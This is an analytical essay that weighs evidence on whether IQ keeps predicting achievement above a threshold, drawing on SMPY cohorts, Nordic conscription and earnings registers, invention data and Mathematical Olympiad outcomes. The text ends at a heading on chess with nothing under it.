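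Part of the minimum may come from the exams that control entry to science rather than from the difficulty of the science. Many of these men had to pass the 11-plus, the exam that decided which British children went to academic secondary schools, and Gibson puts its usual pass mark at an IQ of about 118. But fifteen per cent of the scientists scored lower than that, and some had failed the exam and reached university by other routes.

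The minimum probably also differs between fields. Gibson and Light concluded that IQ seemed unrelated to scientific success above a threshold "which varies according to the particular scientific discipline" (quoted by Rawles). They studied only men who already held Cambridge posts, so they could not tell how a higher score affects the chance of getting one. In Roe's group, the lowest verbal score among the twelve theoretical physicists was equivalent to an IQ of about 160, whereas two experimental physicists scored in the 120s. Twelve people are too few to establish a minimum for theoretical physics, and one eminent theorist with a reliable score of 135 would lower it.

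## What became of the most able 13-year-olds

Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971 and tested its participants before anyone knew which would succeed. In earlier research, Terman's group included relatively few children of the rarest ability, and the psychologist Leta Hollingworth followed only twelve (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001).

SMPY found its participants through talent searches. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) describes how seventh and eighth graders who scored in the top 3 per cent on their schools' ordinary tests could take the SAT. A child who scored 500 in mathematics or 430 on the verbal part before age 13 was in the top 1 in 200, and one who scored 700 or 630 was in the top 1 in 10,000. Between 1972 and 1997 the researchers recruited four groups of these children.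 They have sent the participants questionnaires ever since, and have searched online for their jobs, patents and publications.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) lists four things a study needs to detect differences among people this able: a hard enough test, a large sample, outcomes that are rare even among the gifted, and enough years for careers to develop. A bachelor's degree is too common an outcome. In SMPY's first cohort, 88 per cent of participants earned one (Wai, 2014), so a researcher who counted only bachelor's degrees would find little difference between the ablest participants and the rest.

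### Two versions of the threshold hypothesis

Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, discusses the usual form of the hypothesis, which is about achievement, as is Chollet's claim. Psychologists have also used the name for a claim about creative potential, which they measure with short tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. In that version, IQ and creativity scores rise together up to an IQ of 120 and are unrelated above it. Someone can do well on these tasks and never invent anything, so either version could be true without the other.

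Selina Weiss and colleagues reappraised the creativity version of the threshold hypothesis in 2020, using two samples of about 450 people each. They treated intelligence as a continuous scale, rather than splitting people at 120, and looked for any point where its link with creativity changed. They found none and recommended that psychologists abandon the hypothesis. However, a representative sample of 450 people has only about 40 with IQs above 120 and probably nobody above 150. The study is therefore good evidence against a break at 120, but hardly any evidence about the range from 130 to 170.

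SMPY's researchers consider the achievement version of the threshold hypothesis refuted. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists several papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". One of them, *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010), calls the hypothesis inaccurate. Nearly everyone in SMPY's groups would be far above an IQ of 120, so if the hypothesis were true, the higher and lower scorers among them should have done equally well.

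### Differences within the top 1 per cent

Even among 13-year-olds in the top 1 per cent of ability, those with higher scores went on to achieve more. Lubinski and Benbow added together the mathematical and verbal scores of more than 2,300 such participants and divided them into quarters by total. Over 25 years later, they counted who had a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent, or an income in the top 5 per cent of the country. In the general population, under 2 per cent of people have a doctorate and about 1 per cent have a patent. People in the bottom quarter did far better than that, and people in the top quarter did considerably better still.

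Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) made a similar comparison for mathematics scores alone, among 1,975 people. By age 33, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities. Lubinski and colleagues cite this result against the sceptical letter that *Science* published in 2005.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent only with others who had the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. At each level, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The comparison matters because universities select students by test scores, so high scorers might do better because they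 get better degrees. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern also holds after accounting for the quality of the university.

Comparing people with the same level of degree probably understates the effect of ability. Lower scorers who finish a doctorate are likely to have more of other helpful traits, such as persistence, than higher scorers who finish one, and those traits narrow the gap in later achievement.

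The scores also help to predict what kind of work people will do. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) found that children stronger in mathematics later did different kinds of creative work from children stronger in verbal reasoning. Spatial scores improve the prediction. In the late 1970s, SMPY gave 563 participants extra spatial tests, and by age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a peer-reviewed publication. SAT scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in which of four fields these 160 had contributed to, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18 per cent.

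Interests matter at least as much as ability for the choice of field. Wai and colleagues describe an earlier result in which SAT scores explained 10 per cent of the differences in whether people took degrees in the humanities, in mathematics and science, or in something else. Adding a questionnaire about the participants' values raised the figure to 23 per cent.

### The top 1 in 10,000

*Who Rises to the Top* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 people who had scored at least 700 on the mathematics part of the SAT or 630 on the verbal part before age 13. By 38, many of them had impressive careers. Two were vice presidents of Fortune 500 companies, one had advised an American president on national policy, and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. But the group also included a gunnery sergeant in the Marines and a regional director of a chauffeur service.

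A single group might have been unusually successful by luck, so Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, traced 259 equally able people from Duke University's talent search. These were different children, but the check was not independent, because three of the paper's five authors had also written the SMPY paper.

The table compares both groups with people from the top 1 per cent as a whole.

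| Outcome | Top 1 per cent | Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 24% | 44% | 37% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 23% | 24% | 39% |
| Patent | 12% | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |

The figures in the first column come from different SMPY groups. The data on doctorates cover the first cohort and come from Wai. The data on publications and patents cover the 563 people who took the spatial tests. The tenure rate comes from *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014), which followed 1,650 people to about age 50.

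The two rarer groups have a clear lead over the top 1 per cent only in doctorates. In each of the other three rows, one of them is ahead and the other is level or behind. But those rows are unfair to the rarer groups, because their members were about 38 or 40 when the researchers counted, while the people in the first column were about 48 or 50 and had had ten more years to publish, patent and win tenure. The doctorates are a fairer comparison, since both SMPY groups reported them at about age 33.

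The two groups in the top 1 in 10,000 also differ more than one would expect in a replication. In the first group, 24 per cent had a publication, compared with 39 per cent in the Duke group. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large. The researchers may have searched more thoroughly the second time, or the Duke group may have gone into academic work more often. Since two groups of equal ability differed by 15 percentage points, it is risky to read much into smaller differences between groups of unequal ability.

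### Extrapolating to a gap of 40 points

None of these studies compares people with an IQ of 170 to people with an IQ of 130, so any estimate of the difference in their achievements is an extrapolation. Extrapolating is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a person with a 25 per cent chance of earning a doctorate has odds of 1 to 3. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

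On a normal curve, the bottom quarter of the top 1 per cent has an average IQ of about 136 and the top quarter one of about 147, a gap of 11 points. Assume that the odds of some achievement are three times as high in the top quarter, and that they triple again with every further 11 points. There are 40 ÷ 11, or 3.6, such steps between 130 and 170, so the odds at 170 would be higher by a factor of

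3^(40 ÷ 11) ≈ 55

Even if people with IQs near 170 were 55 times as likely to make a great discovery as those with IQs near 130, the group near 130 would still produce about 130 times as many discoverers because it is so much larger.

The results for the top 1 in 10,000 suggest that an odds ratio of 55 for a 40-point difference in IQ is too high for ordinary professional achievements. On a normal curve, the top 1 per cent has an average IQ of about 140 and the top 1 in 10,000 about 159. If the odds tripled every 11 points, they would rise almost sevenfold over those 19 points, and the share with doctorates would rise from 24 per cent in the top 1 per cent to about 68 per cent in the top 1 in 10,000. The actual share was 44 per cent in the SMPY group and 37 per cent in the Duke group, so the odds were 2.5 and 1.9 times those in the top 1 per cent. At those rates, a 40-point difference would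 multiply the odds by about 7 and about 4.

The doctorate figure for the SMPY group is uncertain. Lubinski and colleagues studied 380 people from the same cohort at the same follow-up and reported that about 52 per cent had doctorates. That share gives an odds ratio of 3.5, or about 14 for a 40-point difference in IQ.

A gap of 40 points also separates the average person from the average member of the top 1 per cent. About 2 per cent of American adults have a doctorate and 1 per cent have a patent. In the top 1 per cent, 24 per cent have a doctorate and 12 per cent have a patent. The odds ratios are about 15 for doctorates and 13 for patents. The true effect of those 40 points is probably larger, because most people with a doctorate or a patent have an IQ well above average, so someone with an IQ of exactly 100 is less likely to have either than the population figures suggest.

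All of this suggests that the odds of earning a doctorate are between 4 and 15 times as high at an IQ of 170 as at 130, rather than 55 times. That is still a substantial difference. If 15 per cent of people at 130 earned doctorates, odds 7 times as high would mean that 55 per cent of people at 170 did.

Even this lower range is doubtful. It assumes that each extra point has the same effect everywhere on the scale, but the quarters of the top 1 per cent only cover IQs from about 136 to 147. The SAT also had too few hard questions to distinguish between some of the most able children. The 21 participants in Kell and colleagues' study who took degrees in astronomy or physics had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics before they were 13, so many were close to the maximum.

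A doctorate is also a poor measure of success in careers that don't require one. Lubinski and colleagues compared the top 1 in 10,000 with graduate students from leading American science programmes and found that almost everyone earning $250,000 or more by their mid-thirties was in the first group. If the most able people more often choose business over research, counts of doctorates and professorships will understate what they achieve.

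The odds of success may also rise faster with IQ for rarer achievements. Many people with an IQ of 130 can finish a doctorate if they work hard enough, but the extra 40 points might matter much more for a discovery that almost nobody can make. SMPY can't show whether this is true, because even several thousand gifted people would probably include very few who make such a discovery.

### Other explanations for the differences

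Several of SMPY's comparisons use only mathematics scores, which are not IQs. Lubinski and Benbow reply that the mathematical and verbal scores together are an excellent measure of general intelligence among students of above-average ability. Lubinski also considers the separate scores an advantage, explaining in Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises* (2014) that an IQ shows whether someone is bright overall, but that the researchers have found specific abilities important too.

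The reply is enough to argue against the threshold hypothesis. If reasoning ability stopped mattering above some point, neither kind of score should predict achievement within the top 1 per cent, and both do. But the reply is a weaker defence of an estimate in IQ points. A full IQ test covers more than the SAT does, so 11 IQ points could easily make less difference to achievement than an equivalent gap in SAT scores.

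Taking part in a talent search may itself help a child. Children who scored well could attend summer programmes, and a letter from a famous university might encourage their parents and teachers. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough of the right education makes an outstanding career more likely. Wai, Lubinski and colleagues (2010) studied how the amount of advanced science and mathematics schooling relates to later achievement in those fields.

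Project Talent, a 1960 survey, tested American high-school students across the whole range of ability but gave them no such help. According to Wai, 23.1 per cent of the ninth graders in its top 1 per cent for mathematics went on to earn doctorates, against 24.0 per cent in SMPY's first cohort. That suggests the talent search did little to raise the number of doctorates.

But the two totals hide a big change for women. Lubinski and colleagues give separate figures for men and women in three studies of the top 1 per cent:

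| Study | Began | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman | 1920s | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The men's doctorate rate barely changed in half a century, although Terman and SMPY gave their participants some help and Project Talent did not. This again suggests that being selected had little effect on whether men earned doctorates, but it can't rule out an effect on their patents or incomes.

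Among women in the top 1 per cent, the odds of earning a doctorate rose sixfold between 1960 and the 1970s. The three studies used different tests, but all chose women from this group, so a difference in ability can hardly explain so sudden a change. Universities and employers had become more open to women, and more women could expect a career that needed a doctorate. This change in circumstances made more than twice as much difference to the odds as the step from the top 1 per cent to the top 1 in 10,000 did in the SMPY groups. This supports Chollet's view that the environment can hold very able people back, but not his claim about scores, because higher scorers did better than lower scorers in the same period.

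Selection also poorly explains the differences between quarters of the top 1 per cent, because everyone in all four had come through a talent search. It could explain them only if the highest scorers received more help than the rest. They probably did to some extent, since parents and teachers can see the scores too, but nobody can say how much of the difference this explains.

Family background is harder to account for. Educated parents may both teach their children mathematics early and help them into good careers, in which case part of the link between scores and success would come from the parents. Families in a talent search are probably more alike than families in general, because they all had to know about the search and want their child to enter, but they still differ. About 30 per cent of the top 1 in 10,000 had at least one parent born abroad. Lubinski and colleagues found the share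 was 41 per cent among the most successful, whom they defined as the doctors, the people earning at least $100,000 and the faculty at top-50 universities.

The comparison by Park and colleagues accounts for parents getting their children into a better university or a longer course of study, but not for other ways parents could matter, such as providing money to start a company. A stricter test would compare siblings with different scores, because they share most of their family circumstances.

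### How large the achievements were

SMPY mostly records whether a person has at least one patent or publication. This measure counts a patent nobody ever used the same as one that created an industry. Chollet's claim was about impact, and a higher chance of having at least one patent or publication is weak evidence of a larger impact.

The few figures on how much each person achieved show enormous differences between people of similar ability. In the study by Kell and colleagues, 49 of the 320 participants had patents. Half of them had three or fewer, but one had 19. One person accounted for 500 of the group's 872 musical productions, and seven people received more than three quarters of the group's grant money. Since everyone in the group had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, test scores explain little of this inequality.

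The averages in these papers don't show that people from the top 1 in 10,000 produced more, or had a greater impact, than people from the top 1 per cent. The 1,650 people in Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, from the top 1 per cent, had 681 patents and 7,572 peer-reviewed articles by about the age of 50, or 0.4 patents and 4.6 articles each. The 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000 had 133 patents and about 480 peer-reviewed publications by 38, or 0.4 patents and 1.5 publications each. This younger group had already matched the older one on patents per person, with over a decade less in which to produce work. Kell and colleagues also acknowledge that their searches may have missed some work.

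The 1,650 had also received $358 million in grants, which the researchers list among the group's accomplishments. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who joined the study when he was 11, joked in a blog post about the paper that he and the other participants had cost the taxpayer a lot. He has a point. Winning a grant shows that other scientists thought the idea was promising, but the money is an input to research that may not lead to anything.

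SMPY's more recent papers mostly cover other topics, such as how participants view their lives at 50 and, in a 2025 paper, what they think of the education they received. Lubinski (2026) lists another paper in preparation, on how and why "intellectually prodigious individuals" benefit communities around the world. It would be relevant to Chollet's claim only if it measured the value of what people did and compared participants with different scores.

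## Test scores, earnings and invention in whole populations

For decades almost every young man in Sweden, Finland and Norway took an intelligence test when the army called him up, and the authorities kept his score. These scores let researchers study most of the men in a country, not just people who entered a talent search as children.

Researchers can match a man's test score to his later tax and education records without learning his name, because every official register uses the same code for him. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* (Van Hootegem, Røgeberg and colleagues, 2023) uses records matched this way for Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1991. In Sweden, researchers can combine enlistment scores with earnings back to 1968, years of schooling, and occupations from the census (*Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*,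 2026).

The tests are short and mostly multiple-choice. According to *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, the Swedish test long had four parts of 40 questions each, covering logic, words, technical understanding and folding shapes. The Finnish test has three parts of 40 questions each and takes 37 minutes. All the Nordic armies convert the result to a scale from 1 to 9, according to Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. Each step is half an SD, 5 is the middle, and about 4 per cent of men should get a 9. Scores on the Norwegian test correlate at 0.72 with the Wechsler adult IQ test, so a conscript's score is a fair but imperfect guide to his IQ.

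### Top earners in three countries

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Better-paid men had higher average scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average stayed at roughly 1 SD above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of about 115. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The sociologists had expected a result like this because they thought family background and early luck largely decide who gets the best jobs.

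They also ranked the men's occupations by prestige and found a similar but weaker plateau. Linköping University (2023) gives accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament as examples of occupations whose prestige differs for reasons unrelated to test scores.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, found the opposite in Finland and Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1 per cent of earners scored 1 SD higher on average than men with median earnings. Average scores rose most steeply among the highest earners, where the Swedish curve is flat. Almost no top earners had very low scores.

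In an earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) ranked men by their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45 and plotted the average score at each rank. His curve is very similar to the Swedish one for the lower 90 per cent of earners. Both are roughly flat at first and turn upwards around the 40th percentile. They differ only in the top tenth, where the Finnish average keeps climbing. Among the best-paid 1 per cent of Finnish men, 29 per cent had the highest of the nine scores. In Sweden, the share with the highest score falls steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

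The three countries are more alike in the average IQ of their top earners than in the slope of the relationship between IQ and earnings. In all three, that average is closer to 115 than to 130.

### Two questions about the same men

The Swedish plateau does not prove that extra intelligence stops raising earnings above an IQ of about 115. Keuschnigg and colleagues studied how able top earners are, whereas the threshold hypothesis is about how well the most able people do. The two can differ, as they do in an invented country of 10,000 men who each earn €30,000, €60,000 or €120,000.

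| IQ | Men | Earn €60,000 | Earn €120,000 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 80 (1%) | €32,400 |
| 115 | 1,800 | 360 (20%) | 72 (4%) | €39,600 |
| 130 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 16 (8%) | €49,200 |

A man with an IQ of 130 is twice as likely to earn €120,000 as a man with an IQ of 115, and eight times as likely as a man with an IQ of 100. Average earnings also rise more between IQs of 115 and 130 than between 100 and 115. A plot of average IQ against earnings would still show a plateau, because men who earn €60,000 and men who earn €120,000 have the same average IQ of 109.

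The plateau shows that ability helps a man in the invented country into the well-paid group but doesn't affect how far he rises within it. Among men who earn at least €60,000, one in six earns €120,000, whatever his IQ. If the Swedish result is right, something similar may be true of Swedish pay. The height of the plateau doesn't show the IQ at which the benefits stop, because it depends mainly on how many people there are at each level of ability. In the invented country the plateau is at 109, but the benefits continue to at least 130.

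persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, makes the same distinction but thinks one can exaggerate it. If an IQ above 115 were a large advantage, he argues, the average among top earners should be pulled above 115. But only about 16 per cent of men score above 115, so the base-rate problem that affects counts of eminent scientists applies here too, and a large advantage can leave the average almost unmoved.

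Terviö also ranked the Finnish men by test score instead of earnings. Average earnings rose with score across the whole range, slightly faster at the top. Men in the top 1 per cent for test scores had wages in the country's top 1 per cent in 11 per cent of the years between ages 35 and 45. The figure for all wage earners is 1 per cent by definition, though it must be higher for men in mid-career. Most top scorers were therefore not top earners, nor did most top earners have the highest score, even though the link between scores and earnings in Finland grows stronger towards the top.

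### Why Sweden might differ

persistentruminator suggests that the results differ because the Finns and Norwegians were older, noting that the Swedish curve flattens less 20 years into men's careers than it does after 10. However, the main Swedish figures are averages over 11 years centred on the age of 40, the same period of life that Terviö used. Terviö also tried the shorter span from 35 to 40 and got nearly the same curve. Pay around 40 could still understate what ability is worth over a whole career in all three countries, since earlier research cited by Van Hootegem and colleagues suggests that scores predict earnings better as people get older.

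Both sides averaged earnings over several years, which removes much of the luck of a single good year. They counted somewhat different income, since Terviö added business income to wages, but his results barely changed when he left it out. Business owners can also turn earnings into capital income, which is often taxed differently, so some of the richest men may rank too low in the wage data. Terviö considers this a possible cause of the disagreement if the two countries classify such income differently.

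The Finnish wage data are also flawed at the very top, because each year every wage in the top 1 per cent is replaced with the median of that group. This reduces the differences among the best-paid men, so it would be more likely to hide a steep slope than to create one.

The samples differ more. According to the Swedish paper, as quoted in washparkprophet (2023), *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals*, 670,203 men entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. Keuschnigg and colleagues kept the 59,387 who had a test score and a full 11 years of work around the age of 40. The top 1 per cent is therefore about 590 men, which is still enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With an SD of 1.98 points on the nine-point scale, the average for 590 men has a standard error of about 0.08 points. The Finnish average rises by about three quarters of a point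 between the 90th percentile of earners and the top.

The makeup of the sample of 59,387 men matters more than its size. Some of them took the army's test in the 1970s, and a man who took it at 18 in 1977 was about 32 in 1991, which is late to enter the labour market. If entering means a first full year of work, the sample leaves out men of his age who had worked steadily since their twenties. Late starters would include men who took long university courses as well as men whose careers had begun badly. It isn't obvious that this mixture would flatten the curve only at the top, but the sample differs from the Finnish one, for which Terviö started with all native-born men.

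The two armies also tested different groups. Swedes took their test before their service began, so the scores cover about 94 per cent of men in the relevant years. Finns took theirs in their first weeks as soldiers, and Terviö has scores for 80 per cent of men. But he has scores for more than 85 per cent of the best-paid tenth, so including the missing men would produce a plateau only if they were very unusual.

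Terviö also wonders whether future top earners in Sweden put less effort into the test. Careless answers from that group could explain why the curve flattens only at the top. Ordinary errors in the scores could not, because they would shrink differences at every level of earnings. The little evidence available does not favour the effort explanation. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that less motivated men in Denmark did somewhat better on the army's test.

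The Finnish curve kept its shape when Terviö replaced the nine-point scale with a finer score based on all the parts of the test, so the scale does not explain the difference from Sweden either. He calls the cause a mystery. The steeper curve is better supported, since Finland and Norway agree and the Swedish sample is the smallest and most selective, but settling the matter would take a new analysis of the full Swedish registers.

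### Who becomes an inventor

Patents are closer than pay to what Chollet meant by impact. The economists Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen matched Finnish army test scores to patent records. According to Terviö's summary, the share of men who became inventors keeps rising up to the highest scores. About 7 per cent of men with the top score on the visual puzzles were inventors, compared with under 1 per cent of those below the median.

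Estimates of how much IQ contributes to the difference between inventors and other people depend on which other factors are included. *The social origins of inventors* (Marginal Revolution, 2017) quotes a version of the study in which IQ accounts for 66 per cent of the variation that the economists' model explains, and parental education for 16 per cent. IQ matters far less for becoming a doctor or a lawyer, where parental education is the main factor, at 40 and 53 per cent respectively. The preliminary version, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), attributes only 16.8 per cent to IQ and 81.7 per cent to the person's own education.

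These figures are compatible. A clever boy is more likely to take an engineering degree, and engineers are more likely to get jobs in which people invent things. A model that includes education therefore attributes to the degree much of what his ability helped him achieve. Both percentages are also shares of only the explained variation, so IQ can account for most of that variation even if the model explains little of who becomes an inventor.

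In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues later tested whether parents' education makes their children more likely to become inventors. Simply comparing families can't show this, because educated parents may pass on talent as well as knowledge. The economists instead used data on 1.45 million Finns and the distance from the parents' home to the nearest university. People who live near a university are more likely to take a master's degree, so if distance is otherwise unrelated to their children's talent, any extra inventors among the children must come from the parents' education. The estimated effect was large. The assumption is open to doubt, because families near universities may differ in other ways, but the result, like the rise in women's doctorates, suggests that surroundings hold some capable people back.

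### Do the benefits level off elsewhere?

The Nordic registers cover men only. Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris included women in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), which combines four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They tested whether a curve fitted the relationship between ability and a wide range of educational, work, health and social outcomes better than a straight line. If ability stopped helping or began to do harm at an IQ of 120, a curve should fit better.

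Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had almost no connection with it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, only another 0.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the few bends mostly failed to appear again in other groups or at other ages. The researchers concluded that higher ability is almost never a disadvantage, and they found no threshold beyond which it stops helping.

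This is strong evidence against a threshold at 100 or 120, because thousands of people in the four studies must have scored above 120. It is weak evidence about much higher scores. A representative group of 48,558 people contains about 1,100 with IQs of 130 or more and about 65 with IQs of 145 or more. If the benefits stopped at 145, this would affect only one person in 740, and a curve fitted to everybody would barely change.

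### Where the scores stop

The registers are large enough to include many men with an IQ of 130, but the army tests were designed to sort recruits and don't distinguish very able men from exceptional ones. *How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior* puts the top band of the Swedish test, a score of 9, at IQs above about 126, so men at 130 and 170 get the same score. On a normal curve, only about one in 26,000 men with a 9 would have an IQ of 170 or more.

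The top band can also come to include a larger share of men over time. The Finnish army kept the boundaries fixed while young men's results improved, and the average score had reached 5.87 before a rescaling in 1996. If the whole curve had shifted without changing shape, about 9 per cent of men would have been getting a 9 by then, and the band would have started at an IQ of about 120.

The table shows roughly how many very high scorers each country's sample should contain if IQs follow a normal curve.

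| | Sweden | Finland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the study | 59,387 | over 350,000 | over 350,000 |
| Highest group the scores distinguish | top 4% | top 1% | top 4% |
| IQ at which that group starts | about 126 | about 135 | about 126 |
| Men with IQs of 130 or more | 1,350 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Men with IQs of 170 or more | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three samples together should contain about one man with an IQ of 170, and his score would not identify him.

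Finland's finer scores make it possible to compare men in the top two percentiles, whose IQs would average about 133 and 140. Terviö found that earnings still rose between the top percentiles, which counts against a threshold at 130. But he weighted the parts of the test to best predict earnings, so his ranking is not quite a ranking by IQ. Extrapolating from a gap of 7 points to one of 40 would also be a big leap. Finer scores might not help much in Norway, where researchers have found that the visual part of the test measures poorly at the upper end, perhaps because it has too few hard questions.

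### Pay and scientific impact

Even if these registers contained thousands of men with IQs of 170, their earnings would be a poor guide to their contributions to science. An employer pays for work that benefits the employer, but most of the value of a scientific discovery goes to other people. A mathematics professor who proves an important theorem publishes it for anyone to use, and may earn the same salary as a colleague who proves nothing of note. The prestige measure has the same weakness, because it scores occupations and so gives every professor the same score.

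High pay can also reflect an industry's profits more than its workers' ability. Wages in finance have risen sharply in recent decades, but Böhm, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found no evidence in Swedish records that finance workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top.

These problems could bias the comparison in either direction. If many of the most able men choose university research over better-paid work, tax records will understate the value of high ability to science. Those who go into finance instead may earn a lot while contributing nothing to science.

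## Ability and achievement within one field

Comparisons of pay mix people in very different jobs, but Chollet's claim is about a person's impact in their own field. Comparing people who have already entered the same field tests the claim more directly. Mathematics has some of the best data, because teenagers from around the world take the same very hard exam every year.

### Olympiad contestants

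At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school pupils work on six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, and counted their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics. The average score was 16 out of 42, so the exam was hard enough to separate very able contestants from exceptional ones.

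Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. The table shows what ten extra points, a little less than one SD, would mean for a contestant with average chances.

| Achievement | Average contestant | With ten more points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 32% |
| Invited speaker at the field's main congress | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.5% |

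Ten more points multiply the odds of a doctorate by about 1.7 and the odds of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, by about 2.5. This difference suggests that ability matters more for rarer achievements, although fewer than a dozen of the contestants won a Fields Medal. SMPY had too few great discoverers to test for this pattern.

Gold medallists who earned a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. But there were only 145 of these medallists and 9,049 graduates, so the graduates won slightly more Fields Medals in total. Some people were in both groups.

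A medal might itself help a career, since it looks good on a university application. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs. Those just above were 1.4 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so medals probably made little difference. Each point on the two hardest problems also predicted later success better than a point on the other four.

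An olympiad score partly measures training, so it can't be treated as an IQ. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people, but they supplied 48 per cent of the contestants and 64 per cent of the gold medallists. Gasser (2019), in *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?*, points out that Greece does very well at the olympiad but only modestly in an international test of ordinary pupils, while Switzerland does the opposite. The score probably measures interest too, because few teenagers practise contest problems for years unless they enjoy them. Such interest also makes a career in mathematics more likely, so it may explain part of the link between scores and careers.

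Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34 per cent fewer publications and receive 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores. Those figures treat differences in logarithms as percentages, and the exact conversions are 29 and 43 per cent. In their model, a contestant from a low-income country publishes about as much as one from a high-income country who scored 12 points lower. That difference is wider than the whole range of bronze-medal scores in 2000, which ran from 11 to 20 points.

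This gap supports Chollet's view that circumstances hold able people back, but some of it may arise because equal olympiad scores do not always reflect equal ability. Pupils in poor countries may train harder for the olympiad because success can help them get into a university, in which case they would have less mathematical ability than pupils elsewhere with the same score. Better training in rich countries would have the opposite effect. Medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than other medallists to hold academic posts outside mathematics, so they do not seem to have gone into other research instead.

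Gasser studied the eight-person Hungarian team that won in 1971. Seven stayed in mathematics, and several became professors. The eighth, András Nagy, took a mathematics degree and later did stem-cell research in Canada. On a job-prestige scale from 20 to 187, the Hungarians averaged 156.5 and the Swedish team of the same year averaged 142.8. With so few people, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Like the prestige measure in the Swedish study of pay, the scale is too crude to show differences in impact between professors.

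### A minimum score for physics and mathematics

Hsu and Schombert (2010), in *Data Mining the University*, looked for scores below which students hardly ever succeed. They compared the SAT scores of 4,420 University of Oregon graduates with their grades in advanced courses in their own subjects, and found a correlation of 0.40. In most subjects, some students with low scores earned excellent grades. But in physics and mathematics, nobody who scored below about 600 out of 800 on the math SAT had a grade average above 3.5, which is an even mix of As and Bs and roughly what a graduate school requires.

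The sample included only 77 physics graduates and 60 mathematics graduates. Judging by the averages and spreads that Hsu and Schombert report, about 30 of them scored below 600. If grades rose steadily with scores, with no threshold, only about three of those 30 would be expected to average above 3.5, and there would be about a 1 in 25 chance that none did. Hsu and Schombert call the evidence "modest".

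Hsu and Schombert's *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics* (2010) adds grades from an introductory physics course, which show a similar pattern, and explains how a threshold could arise as a modest disadvantage in each course adds up to a large one over a whole degree. Suppose a student needs at least eight As in sixteen advanced courses to get into graduate school. A student with a 50 per cent chance of an A in each course has a 60 per cent chance of getting at least eight. With a 30 per cent chance in each course, that falls to 7 per cent, and with a 20 per cent chance, to 0.7 per cent.

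This calculation exaggerates the threshold because it gives everyone with the same SAT score the same chance of an A. A diligent student who scored 550 may do much better than the average student with that score, and would have that advantage in all sixteen courses.

Ability can still matter above a minimum score. Hsu and Schombert estimate that 600 is around the 85th percentile of the whole population, which would correspond to an IQ of about 116. The share of students with high grades keeps rising above 600, and they think a student needs a score well above 700, which only a few per cent of people could reach, for an even chance of averaging 3.5. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120.

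### IQ and practice in chess

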